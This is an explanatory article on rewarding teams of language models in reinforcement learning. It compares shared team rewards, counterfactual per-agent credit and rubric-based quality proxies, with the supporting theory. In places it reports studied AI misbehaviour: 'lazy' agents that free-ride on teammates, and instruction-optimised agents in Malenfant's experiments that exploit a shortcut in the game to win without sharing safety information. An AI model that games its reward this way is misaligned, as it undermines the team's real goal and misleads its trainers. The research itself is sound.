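# Team rewards and per-agent quality signals in training teams of language models

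## The question and the three ways to reward a team

Several language models can work on one task as a team, each with its own prompt and its own part of the job. Many developers build such teams from prompts alone. Others also train the models with reinforcement learning. The team attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts each model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning call each model an agent.

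Training usually scores the team as a whole. In a three-agent team that writes software, for example, a planner reads the task and writes a plan, a coder turns the plan into a program, and a reviewer reads the program and corrects it. The training system then runs the corrected program against ten unit tests, which are small automatic checks that each pass or fail. The team reward is the share of tests that pass. If eight pass, the team gets 0.8, but you can't tell from that number whether the plan was good or the coder made up for a bad one. Working out how much of the reward each agent's output earned is the problem of credit assignment. The question is whether the team reward is enough to teach each agent its part, or whether training also needs a separate measure of how well each agent did.

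### From a test score to an update

A rollout is one complete run of the team on one task, from plan to test score. The algorithm uses rollouts to estimate the policy gradient, which is the direction to change a model's weights to raise the expected reward. The simplest way to estimate it is to find, for each output the model wrote, the weight change that would make that output more probable, and multiply that change by the reward.

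Suppose the team makes four rollouts on the same task and scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. All four scores are positive, so the simple estimate makes all four outputs more probable, the better ones by more. Over very many rollouts this estimate is accurate, but with four it is mostly noise. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the group's mean score. Here the mean is 0.5, and subtracting it leaves differences, called advantages, of +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. Training now makes the outputs from the two better rollouts more probable and those from the two worse ones less probable.

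A baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the agent's own output. The group mean breaks this rule because it includes each rollout's own score, but the effect is small. The other three rollouts in the 0.8 rollout's group average 0.4, so an independent baseline would give it an advantage of +0.4 instead of +0.3. With four rollouts, every advantage is exactly three quarters of what it would be with an independent baseline, which changes the size of the step but not its direction.

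Group normalisation, which scores each rollout against others on the same task, comes from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method for training single models. The GRPO formula in *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning models, also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. That turns the four advantages into about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Dividing can turn a small lead into a large advantage. In a group that scored 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the best rollout is ahead by a single test, but its advantage after division is +1.73, larger than any in the first group.

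### MAGRPO, the shared-reward method

*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) extends this scheme to teams under the name MAGRPO (Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization). For a given task, each agent receives one prompt and writes *G* responses. The algorithm combines the agents' first responses into one joint answer, their second responses into another, and so on, producing *G* joint answers. A reward model or a fixed set of rules gives each joint answer a single score. If the task allows several turns, feedback such as error messages goes into the agents' next prompts and the cycle repeats, up to a turn limit.

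The algorithm then works backwards from the last turn. For each turn *t* and each rollout *g* it adds up the rewards from that turn to the end, which gives the return *R*, and subtracts the group's mean return:

$$\hat{A}_t^{(g)} = R_t^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R_t^{(k)}$$

Each agent *i* finally takes a gradient step on

$$J(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \hat{A}_t^{(g)} \log \pi_{\theta_i}\big(a_{i,t}^{(g)} \mid h_{i,t}\big)\right]$$

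where π is the agent's policy (the probabilities it gives to possible responses), *a* is the response it wrote and *h* is what it had seen so far. The index *i* stands on the policy, the response and the history. It does not stand on the advantage, which is the same number for every agent, and that is all that shared-reward training means. Liu and colleagues subtract the mean without dividing by the spread. They also leave out two of GRPO's usual restraints, the clipping of large updates and the penalty for drifting away from the original model.

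Liu and colleagues use a shared reward mainly for practical reasons. Earlier work on training several models mostly gave each agent an individual or role-specific reward. Liu and colleagues object that each of these rewards has to be designed by hand, that the designs are rarely well justified, and that conflicting rewards can undermine the cooperation they are meant to encourage. A joint reward lets the agents specialise as the task demands. The second reason is scale. Older team methods train a critic, a separate model that predicts future reward from the whole team's situation, and critics work poorly with the enormous range of texts a language model can write. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) repeats this point in adopting the method, calling a central critic computationally demanding and unstable at this scale. The underlying idea is older than language models.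 *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies MAGRPO's update with the decentralised policy gradient of Peshkin and colleagues.

A joint reward still takes some design work. In the coding experiments of Liu and colleagues, one agent writes a helper function, the other writes the main function, and their joint reward has four levels. The first level rewards the presence of both functions, the second valid syntax, and the third the number of unit tests passed. The fourth is a bonus if the main function uses the helper properly. Points at one level count only if the team has met the levels before it. Writing the bonus required someone to think about what cooperation looks like, but unlike with role-specific rewards, both agents receive the same total.

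Training with that reward clearly helps. Liu and colleagues selected or wrote a set of problems that split naturally into two functions. On these, an untrained pair of 3-billion-parameter models working in parallel passed 40.1% of the tests. After single-turn training, the pair passed 71.2%, compared with 66.7% for one fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, many of which are hard to divide, the pair rose from 42.5% to 61.6%, slightly below the 64.8% of a single untrained 7-billion-parameter model. None of the comparison teams were trained, so these figures are evidence that a shared reward can work, but they don't show whether another signal would have worked better. Later authors test other signals against MAGRPO. *MAS-OPD* (2026), for instance, includes it as a baseline, with all role-specific rewards removed to match the original.

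### Three signals for the same rollout

Go back to the planner, the coder and the reviewer, and to the rollout that scored 0.8 in a group with mean 0.5. Under shared-reward training each of the three agents gets +0.3. (In the experiments of Liu and colleagues the agents answer simultaneously, while here they answer in turn, but the update has the same form.)

The training system could also reward each agent by comparing the team's original score with the scores the team gets when that agent redoes its work. It keeps the task, has the planner write three other plans, and lets the coder and the reviewer finish the job from each. If these runs score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, their mean is 0.4. The team originally scored 0.8, so the planner's reward is 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4. Next, the system keeps the original plan and has the coder write three other programs, which score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 after review. Their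 mean is 0.7, so the coder's reward is +0.1. Finally, the system keeps both the plan and the program and has the reviewer write three other reviews. The team scores 0.8 each time, so the reviewer's reward is 0.

This is derived credit, which means credit for one agent that comes from team rewards alone. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this kind of substitution, with several continuations for each alternative message. Averaging over the continuations matters because part of the planner's +0.4 in the example comes from the coder's good luck on that run. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) removes the agent instead of replacing its message, so it compares the team's reward with and without that agent. If the coder would have scored 0.8 with no plan, the plan earns zero credit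 by removal, even though it beat the planner's other plans by 0.4.

A third way is to score the plan itself. A language model might use a rubric to rate whether each plan covers the edge cases and names the data structures, giving the four plans in the group 0.5, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. If the planner's reward is the test score plus this rating, the four totals are 1.3, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.9, with a mean of 1.2. Relative to that mean, the plan behind the best program now gets only +0.1, while the plan in the second rollout, which has a higher rating, gets +0.3. The rating is a per-agent quality proxy, a separate score of one agent's output that stands in for its contribution. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) uses a reward of this form, adding a local reward for each role to a weighted team reward. For a coder and a tester, the team reward is the program's pass rate on a trusted set of tests.

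| Signal for the 0.8 rollout | Planner | Coder | Reviewer | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Test scores of four rollouts |
| Derived credit | +0.4 | +0.1 | 0 | Test scores of the rollout and nine re-runs |
| Team reward plus a rating of the plan | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Test scores of four rollouts and a rubric |

The last two rows both give the planner a number of its own, but only the third row's number comes from judging the plan. In the second row, the training system ran more programs against the same ten tests and subtracted their scores, so a signal per agent does not require a proxy per agent. The extra computation in this example is nine further test scores for one rollout. A rubric needs no re-runs, but it depends on an opinion about what good plans look like, which may be wrong.

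The objection that shared rewards treat all agents alike supports using agent-specific signals, but showing that these signals should come from a rubric or a judge requires a further argument.

A team reward can also be built from proxies for quality. In the writing experiments of Liu and colleagues, two agents summarise a post at different lengths, and the team reward combines the lengths of the texts, the overlap of their vocabulary and a count of transition words. These are fairly crude proxies for good writing, but they score the pair together, and both agents get the same total.

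Some methods are harder to classify. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes LLM-MCA, in which a language model with fixed weights reads the record of an episode, including the team's rewards, and assigns a credit to each agent at each step. The method belongs with the proxies because, although the team reward is an input, the credits are only as good as the model's reading of the record. A second method from Li and colleagues also belongs there. Its agents rate themselves and each other, and the ratings adjust a reward that depends mostly on whether the final answer is correct.

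### Free-riding

In the example, the reviewer made no difference to the result. Perhaps it wrote "looks good" and changed nothing. It still got +0.3 under the team reward. An agent is free-riding when it is rewarded for a team success to which it contributed nothing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on the others, as a persistent problem in both classical multi-agent learning and teams of language models. Liu and colleagues found something similar on HumanEval problems that do not divide well, where training drifted towards a main function that merely wraps the helper's function.

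An agent can also harm its team and still collect the same reward. Li and colleagues study pairs that solve mathematics problems, in which a Thinker writes the reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. In some pairings, the Solver did better alone than with the Thinker's help. Under a shared reward, the Thinker still gets credit whenever the Solver answers correctly. Li and colleagues argue that this encourages free-riding, and that comparing the full team with the team minus one agent removes the undeserved reward.

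The +0.3 that the reviewer got for writing "looks good" in the 0.8 rollout is noise, but it doesn't by itself show that shared-reward training teaches an agent to be idle. The reviewer may well have written the same thing in the 0.2 rollout, where it got −0.3. If its words make no difference to the score, the undeserved rewards and penalties tend to cancel over many rollouts.

### How much research there is

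Little of the work on credit assignment deals with teams. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveyed credit assignment in reinforcement learning for language models up to 31 July 2026 and kept 69 papers out of 92 records. Of these, 56 propose a core method for assigning credit and 13 contribute something related, such as a reward design. Among the core methods, 21 are for reasoning by a single model, 31 are for agents that act over many turns or for a mixture of settings, and 4 are for teams.

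M-GRPO, SHARP, MAPPA and Dr. MAS address different problems. According to Zhang, M-GRPO compares outcomes across different team compositions, while SHARP combines the team reward with an estimate of each agent's marginal contribution and a score for tool use. MAPPA has an AI evaluator reward every action. Dr. MAS changes how training normalises each agent's rewards. Zhang declines to rank them, because the papers differ in base models, tasks and budgets.

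The count is somewhat strict because Zhang included only papers whose main contribution is a new way of assigning credit. He also classified the methods of Chen and colleagues and of Li and colleagues outside the multi-agent group, although both papers train teams. He warns that his search was not systematic and may have missed work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a broader survey with a cutoff of 4 May 2026, includes 84 entries, 51 of them directly about teams of language models. Zhang tagged 10 of the 84 as using a shared reward and 15 as using a hybrid one, and he presents these as counts of a hand-picked collection, not as estimates for the field.

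## Theory: what a team reward guarantees and what it costs

When every agent is trained on the team reward, each agent's updates move it, on average, in the direction that most improves the team's expected score. The updates are noisy, however, because they also reflect chance variation in what its teammates do. Most of the theory is about how large this noise is and how to reduce it.

### Why the shared update is correct on average

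Suppose *K* agents work on a task. Agent *i* receives an input *h*, which may include what earlier agents wrote, and writes an output *a* with a probability that depends on its weights θ. The probability *p* of a whole rollout is the product of the *K* agents' probabilities. The team's expected reward *J* is the average of the reward *R* over all possible rollouts, weighted by *p*.

Agent *i*'s weights appear in only one factor of that product. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so every other agent's term drops out:

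$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \sum_a p(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log \pi_{\theta_j}(a_j \mid h_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid h_i)\big]$$

The expression on the right is the weight change that makes agent *i*'s own output more probable, multiplied by the team reward and averaged over rollouts. Shared-reward training estimates this quantity, so its gradient estimate is correct. This still holds when agents share one set of weights, in which case their terms are added together.

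*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) proved that agents making this update separately take the same steps as a central learner that controls all of them. The agents don't need to know what the others chose, but they must learn simultaneously from the same rollouts. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies teams that update one agent at a time within a batch. If the planner is updated first, the old rollouts no longer show the plans that the coder will receive. Reweighting the rollouts corrects for this, but the variance of the correction can grow exponentially with the number of agents already updated.

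Following the gradient leads only to a local optimum. Peshkin and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives the team a reward of 5, and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents pick *a* or *b*, and the team gets 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. If the second agent picks at random, the risky branch is worth 0 on average, so the first agent learns to play safe. The second agent's choice then no longer affects the reward, so training doesn't push it toward either letter, and the team stays at 5. Any other gradient-correct signal produces the same average update, so it would also leave the team at 5.

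### Why it is noisy

In a team of *K* agents that each add +1 or −1 to the reward at random, each agent has to learn from the total that +1 is better. Up to a constant factor, each rollout gives an agent an estimate equal to its own choice times the total. This product equals the agent's true effect, which is 1, plus its choice times the sum of the other agents' choices. The second term has mean zero and variance *K* − 1. The correlation between one agent's contribution and the total is 1/√*K*.

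| Agents | Correlation with the total | Variance of one estimate | Rollouts for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 100 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 8 | 800 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 15 | 1,500 |

The number of rollouts needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the size of the team. Deshmukh and colleagues likewise describe MAGRPO's shared signal as correct in expectation, with a variance that grows linearly in the number of agents. Subtracting the group's mean score removes the effect of task difficulty, which is the same for all the rollouts, but leaves the variance from teammates' luck, which differs from one rollout to the next.

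A small team can be noisier than its number of agents suggests. If one agent adds ±1 and its two teammates each add ±3, the first agent's correlation with the total is 1/√19, or 0.23, as low as in a team of 19 equal agents. A reviewer whose corrections rarely change the score would be in the first agent's position. The noise shrinks when teammates behave consistently, since an agent that writes much the same thing every time adds little variation.

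### Subtracting what the teammates did

Wolpert and Tumer described this signal-to-noise problem in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001). They call a system in which every agent receives the whole system's reward a team game. A team game is *factored*, meaning that an action that improves an agent's own payoff also improves the system's result. But it has high *opacity*, because each agent's payoff also depends on everyone else's actions.

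They propose difference rewards, which subtract from the system's reward a quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. Such a reward is still factored, because the agent can't raise its payoff by changing the subtracted part. One difference reward, the *aristocrat utility*, subtracts the average reward the system would get if the agent redrew its action while the others kept theirs. In the ±1 team, this leaves each agent with exactly its own +1 or −1.

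The aristocrat utility is hard to use because its average depends on how likely the agent is to take each action, and training changes those probabilities. The *wonderful life utility* avoids this by replacing the agent's action with a fixed one. The replacement can be a null action, as if the agent had never existed, or an artificial average of all its actions.

Wolpert and Tumer tested these rewards on a problem in which players choose which of seven nights to visit a bar, and a night is less enjoyable if too few or too many people come. Players rewarded with total enjoyment did adequately in small groups and got worse as the group grew. Performance fell much less with difference rewards, and subtracting the result for an average action worked better than subtracting the result for a null action.

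Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, put these ideas in terms of policy gradients. They model teams in which agents write in parallel and a mechanism such as a router picks one answer, as well as pipelines in which each agent builds on the last. Their baseline lemma gives a precise condition for a baseline *B* to be harmless, which is that the agent's own output carries no information about the expected value of *B*:

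$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid h_i, a_i] = \mathbb{E}[B \mid h_i]$$

The proof uses the fact that an agent's output probabilities always add up to 1. The parameter changes that would make each output more probable therefore average to zero when weighted by those probabilities. They still average to zero when multiplied by a number that doesn't depend on the output.

When agents work in parallel, an agent's baseline can depend on everything its teammates wrote, but in a pipeline it can depend only on what came before that agent. The reviewer's baseline can depend on the plan and the program, but the planner's cannot depend on the program, because the coder wrote it from the plan. Subtracting the program's quality from the planner's reward would remove part of the planner's effect.

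Deshmukh and colleagues extend the aristocrat utility to pipelines on this basis. Each agent's baseline is the expected team reward given the work it received, when that agent and every later one produce new outputs. For the first agent, this is the average score on the task, which shared-reward training already subtracts. In the earlier example, shared-reward training with an independent baseline would have given the planner the same +0.4 as derived credit, because a run with a new plan is an ordinary rollout. Holding earlier work fixed therefore helps the coder and the reviewer, but not the planner.

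### What derived credit can and cannot improve

The baseline lemma narrows the case for derived credit. If the credit has the form "reward minus baseline" and the baseline meets the lemma's condition, its average update is the same as that of the team reward. It can't correct a badly chosen team reward or lead the agents to a different goal. Ben-Gal and Tong conclude that it can help only by lowering the noise. (Paying the reward only to the agent whose answer the router picked is not of this form, and they prove that it is biased.)

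They also split the variance of the update into three parts. Let ω be the squared length of the agent's weight change before multiplication by the reward, and ω̄ its average given what the agent saw. Let β be the baseline, *B*\* the best possible baseline, and ζ any remaining random error in the signal. Then

$$\text{variance} = \text{irreducible part} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\bar\omega\,(\beta - B^\star)^2\big]}_{\text{baseline mismatch}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\omega\,\zeta^2\big]}_{\text{noise}}$$

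The irreducible part comes from the agent trying different outputs, and no signal of this form can remove it. The mismatch measures how far the baseline is from the best one. The last term covers the remaining variation once the agents have written their outputs, such as the router's random choice or errors in estimating credit.

In the ±1 team, the best baseline is the sum of the teammates' contributions. Shared reward uses a baseline of 0 instead. The irreducible part is zero and there is no further noise, so the whole variance of *K* − 1 comes from the mismatch between the two baselines. In general, the best baseline is an average of the reward, given the teammates' outputs, that gives more weight to those of the agent's outputs that would change its parameters more. It equals the expected reward given the teammates' outputs only if the size of that change is uncorrelated with the reward.

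A derived credit has lower variance than shared reward exactly when its mismatch and noise together are smaller than shared reward's. This condition can fail because the system has to estimate the baseline. For example, if the system estimates each agent's baseline in the ±1 team by re-running the team once with a fresh choice from that agent, each estimate is off by 1 in one direction or the other. The variance is therefore 1, which is no better than shared reward when there are two agents.

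With nine agents, shared reward has a variance of 8 on a single rollout. Derived credit has far less, but it needs nine re-runs as well as the original rollout, or ten scores in total. Using ten ordinary rollouts instead would reduce the variance under shared reward to 0.8. Re-runs give lower variance than shared reward for the same number of scores if there are more of them and the system also trains on them. With three re-runs per agent, which takes 28 scores, the variance is 0.17, compared with 0.29 for shared reward.

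Both groups of researchers propose ways to estimate credit without re-running the team. Ben-Gal and Tong train a critic to predict the team reward from the outputs of a random subset of the agents. Deshmukh and colleagues fit a regression to the rewards already in the batch and have the language models write more continuations, without scoring them.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the signal gives the correct gradient on average, however inaccurate the critic is, as long as the critic doesn't use the output of the agent receiving the credit. The critic's errors then only add variance. The proof doesn't cover taking the difference between two predictions when one of them uses that agent's output, or dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does.

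Less noise makes updates more accurate and allows faster training. For simple gradient steps, Ben-Gal and Tong use the standard result that the largest step guaranteed to improve the expected reward is inversely proportional to the average squared size of the update. In the ±1 team that average is *K*, so under shared reward a team of nine can safely take steps only a ninth as large as an agent with a perfectly clean signal can. They tested this prediction by training teams of nine language models.

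### What the rewards reveal about each agent

Team rewards alone aren't enough to determine which agent mattered. Ben-Gal and Tong prove this with two systems, each with two agents that output 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reward is the first agent's output in one system and the second agent's output in the other. In both systems the reward is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the reward records look alike even though the first agent fully determines the reward in one system and has no effect on it in the other.

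Pairing each reward with the outputs that produced it removes the ambiguity. In the first system, the reward is 1 whenever the first agent outputs 1, while in the second, the reward is unrelated to that agent's output. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that their critic, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, recovers the expected reward for any subset of the agents' outputs, and therefore each agent's contribution. They don't show how much data this takes.

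Shared-reward training already uses such pairs, because it multiplies each reward by the weight change for that agent's output. The result about records that contain only rewards is therefore not an objection to shared-reward training.

A separate difficulty is that an agent's contribution depends on its teammates. Suppose two agents each write half of a program that is worth 1 when complete and 0 otherwise. If each agent's contribution were a fixed number, both numbers would have to be 0, since neither half is worth anything alone, yet they would also have to add up to 1. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that fixed numbers can account for the value of every possible group only if the agents never interact, so that each adds the same amount whoever else is present.

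They instead define an agent's contribution relative to the agents already there. In the example, the first agent contributes 0 if it starts alone and 1 if it joins the second. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint gain in game theory, averages an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join, which gives each agent one half. This is a reasonable summary, but it doesn't give the value of either agent alone.

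An agent's measured contribution also depends on whether the system deletes an absent agent or redraws its output by having it write something new. Deleting an agent from the middle of a pipeline may stop the pipeline from working, but the system can always redraw an agent's output. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that contributions based on redrawing are gradient-correct for any group of teammates. For deletion, they guarantee this only when comparing the full team to the team without that agent.

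A single number can still work as a training signal when agents' contributions interact. In each rollout, an agent needs only a number that, combined with the agent's weight changes, gives the right gradient on average. Interaction is a bigger problem for methods that assume there is none when they estimate credit. The basic version of *COSAC* models the expected reward as a sum of separate contributions, and Deshmukh and colleagues bound its bias by how badly that model fits. If a task gives a reward only when two agents choose differently, a plain sum can't represent the reward, so they add terms for pairs of agents.

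### When local rewards need far fewer trials

Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2005), proved that the disadvantage of relying on a team reward applies to every learning algorithm that receives only that reward, not just to policy gradients. In their example, each of *n* agents chooses once between two actions, one of which is right, and the reward is the share of agents that chose correctly.

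That reward can take only *n* + 1 values. After *m* trials there are at most (*n* + 1)^*m* possible reward records, so an algorithm without randomness can end up with at most that many different sets of choices. But there are 2^*n* ways to assign the right actions, and any one set of choices is nearly right for only a tiny fraction of them. To come within a small margin of the best result on every such problem, the algorithm needs at least

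$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n - \log 4}{\log(n+1)}$$

trials, which is roughly linear in *n* apart from the logarithm. Bagnell and Ng show that the bound holds for randomised algorithms too.

This bound also applies to derived credit, because derived credit comes from team rewards too and each re-run counts as a trial. Better baselines can use the same information more efficiently, but in the worst case only a new source of information changes how the number of trials needed grows. This is the strongest theoretical argument for giving agents a signal beyond the team reward.

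The argument is weak for small teams, however. For nine agents the formula gives 0.65, so it guarantees only that the algorithm needs at least one trial. For 100 agents it gives about 7 trials, and for a network of 100,000 traffic lights, one of the paper's examples, about 2,800. These are lower bounds, and a real algorithm may need many more trials. But the theorem doesn't show that a team of three or nine language models needs anything more than a team reward.

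With local rewards, each agent can see whether its own choice was right, so all of them can learn from the same trial. The probability that a given agent's estimate is badly wrong falls exponentially with the number of trials, so the number of trials needed to make all *n* estimates accurate grows only with log *n*. Bagnell and Ng prove this for a class of methods that estimate how the environment behaves and then compute a good policy from the estimates.

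Their proof makes assumptions that a language-model pipeline mostly fails to meet:

- The team reward is the average of local rewards that the algorithm can observe. The share of unit tests that a program passes is not the average of a plan score, a code score and a review score.
- Each agent has a limited set of states and actions, and the number of trials may grow as a polynomial in the size of those sets. A language model can write an astronomical number of different texts.
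- A method of exploring tries every action in every local situation reasonably often. No training run could try every possible plan.
- Only a limited number of known neighbours directly influence each agent. A short pipeline meets this condition easily.

A rubric that rates plans is therefore not a local reward in the theorem's sense, because its ratings need not add up to the test score. The first condition would hold if many agents each repaired a separate file, each file had the same number of its own tests, and the team reward was the share of all tests passed. But then each agent's signal would come from splitting up the team reward, and no separate judgment of quality would be needed.

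Bagnell and Ng also compared policy-gradient learners that used local rewards with ones that used the global reward, in a simulated network of computers that sometimes fail. The number of examples the global learner needed grew roughly linearly with the number of agents, while the local learner needed about the same number at every size they tried, up to more than 100 agents. They caution that the local learner is not guaranteed to reach the best result for the team, because an agent that looks only at its own neighbourhood can miss its effects elsewhere.

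### Free-riding needs a private cost

Economists have a well-known argument that team members do too little when they share the team's result. Holmstrom (1982), *Moral Hazard in Teams*, presents it as a free-rider problem among people who work together and divide what they produce. Suppose two partners split their output equally, and an extra hour of work would cost one of them $6 and raise output by $10. The hour is worth working, but that partner would get only $5 for it and so doesn't work it.

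*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes that completes Holmstrom's proof, sets out the general case. Each member chooses an effort that nobody else can see and bears a private cost for it. A sharing rule pays each member according to total output, and the payments must add up to that output. Border proves that no such rule makes the efforts that are best for the team an equilibrium, where no member gains by changing only their own effort. To choose the best effort, each member would have to receive the full value of any extra output, and the rule can't give that to every member at once.

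More complicated sharing rules don't help. When output falls a little, nobody can tell who slacked off, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each of them. With *n* members, the cuts add up to about *n* times the lost output, but a rule that pays out exactly what the team produces can cut total pay only by the amount lost. The problem can be solved if payments don't have to equal output. Each member could then get a bonus larger than the cost of the effort if output reaches the target, and nothing otherwise. Holmstrom argues that this gives firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships, because an owner can run such a scheme.

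Shared-reward training doesn't have this problem, for two reasons. First, the algorithm can give every agent the full reward, so when a team of three scores 0.8, each agent gets 0.8 instead of a third of it. Second, an agent trained only on the team reward isn't penalized for its own effort, so even if the algorithm split the reward equally, the agent would still gain from anything that raised the total.

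Agents in a team of language models can still end up doing very little. Holmstrom's argument doesn't explain this, but the coordination game of Peshkin and colleagues suggests a reason. Once the rest of the team has learned to work around an agent, its output no longer affects the score, and its average update falls to zero.

Developers can reintroduce private costs, for example by penalizing each agent for the length of its own output. An agent that gets the full team reward minus its own penalty still weighs that penalty against the whole benefit to the team, at least if its output doesn't change the other agents' penalties. Holmstrom's problem fully returns when an agent bears the whole penalty but gets only a share of the benefit.

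Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a text game with this structure. Each agent must choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe, and only another agent can find out which. That agent can either answer a question of its own, which earns it 0.35, or forgo that reward and incur a query cost *k* to identify the unsafe option and post a warning.

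To isolate the incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour in a two-agent version, so that the team succeeded if the tested model made the query and failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1, and the tested model received a share α of it. The model gained from querying only if α was greater than 0.35 + *k*, where *k* is the query cost. At a query cost of 0.10, a model with a 40% share would lose 0.05 by querying, even though the pair as a whole would gain.

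Three models followed this boundary closely across nine query costs. The share at which a model began to query more than half the time differed from the prediction by an average of 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol never queried when it stood to lose 0.05 by doing so, and always queried when it stood to gain 0.05.

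Other models helped when doing so lowered their own payoff. Anthropic's Fable 5 made the query in 97.9% of these cases, and even Opus 4.8 did in 46.3%. Both answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they hadn't misunderstood the game. In their written reasoning, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

This experiment measured how existing models respond to stated payoffs, without training them. It suggests that an agent may neglect its team if its instructions give it a private cost and a small share of the benefit, but it does not show that shared-reward training produces such agents.

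Another of Malenfant's experiments comes closer to training on a team reward. He used GEPA, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions in response to the game's overall score. That score combined individual results with a bonus for team success and subtracted a penalty for queries. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, and agents made the query in 0.3% of opportunities, down from 51.1%.

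The agents had found a shortcut in the original game. The unsafe option always looked most valuable, so they could avoid it without asking anyone. When Malenfant removed that pattern, agents with the rewritten instructions succeeded 12.5% of the time, and when he reversed it, they never succeeded. Without the rewritten instructions, Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of those games, respectively.

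The score had worked as designed, since the queries really were unnecessary in the games used for optimisation. But the agents learned to win those games rather than to share information. Malenfant's own method, CREDIT, changes both the games and how credit is assigned. It creates versions of a game that look identical but have different unsafe options, replays each with and without the query, and gives credit only if the query improves the score in every version. This credit comes from game scores, with no judge of message quality, although CREDIT also ranks instructions by whether agents use valid formats and act correctly on warnings. With CREDIT, Muse Spark 1.1 and Opus 4.8 kept making the query and using the answer even when the pattern changed, while smaller open models often failed to act on the warnings they received.

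## Theory: what a quality proxy adds and when it misleads

A quality proxy helps most when the team almost never succeeds. If every rollout in a group fails, the scores are all the same and provide no training signal.

### When every rollout fails

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, train single models on mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem, each scored 1 or 0. If all eight attempts score 0, the group mean is 0 and so is every advantage. The same happens when all eight of a team's rollouts fail, which has probability (1 − *p*)⁸ if each rollout succeeds independently with probability *p*.

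| Success rate | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Groups with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| 5% | 66% | 0% | 34% |
| 20% | 17% | 0% | 83% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |

At a success rate of 1%, the system needs about 13 groups on average, or just over 100 rollouts, to get one that contains a success. The table also assumes that all tasks are equally hard. A team that succeeds half the time on a tenth of its tasks and never on the rest has an average success rate of 5%, but 90% of its groups fail entirely.

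Credit computed from the same eight scores doesn't help, because the scores are all zero and so are the differences between them. The planner could try again, but a run with a new plan is an ordinary rollout with the same small chance of success.

A proxy can still tell the failed rollouts apart. If a rubric gives the eight plans ratings between 0.3 and 0.9, the planner's update favours the plans with higher ratings. If those plans are better, the team reaches its first success sooner. The ratings add information that the team reward doesn't contain, so Bagnell and Ng's lower bound on the number of trials doesn't apply.

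This argument is strongest for pass-or-fail scores. When the team reward is the share of ten unit tests passed, it is less common for all eight rollouts in a group to score zero. Liu and colleagues' reward also gives points for valid syntax before any test passes. A finer team reward can therefore supply some of the missing training signal without scoring agents separately. Larger groups help too, but even with 64 rollouts, a 1% success rate leaves 53% of groups with no successes.

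The proxy also affects training most when success is rare. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups contain no successful run, so the ratings alone determine the planner's update in those groups.

### Climbing two objectives at once

The simplest way to use a proxy is to add it to the team reward. If *R* is the team reward, *q* the rating of the plan and λ the weight on the rating, the planner's reward is *R* + λ*q*. Its average update is then

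$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R+\lambda q] = \nabla_\theta J + \lambda\,\nabla_\theta Q$$

where *J* is the expected team reward and *Q* the expected rating. The planner climbs both. If the two gradients point the same way, the rating speeds up training, and if they conflict, the result depends on λ.

Suppose plan A succeeds 60% of the time and is rated 0.5, while plan B succeeds 50% of the time and is rated 0.9.

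| λ | Plan A | Plan B | Plan that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.59 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.725 | Neither |
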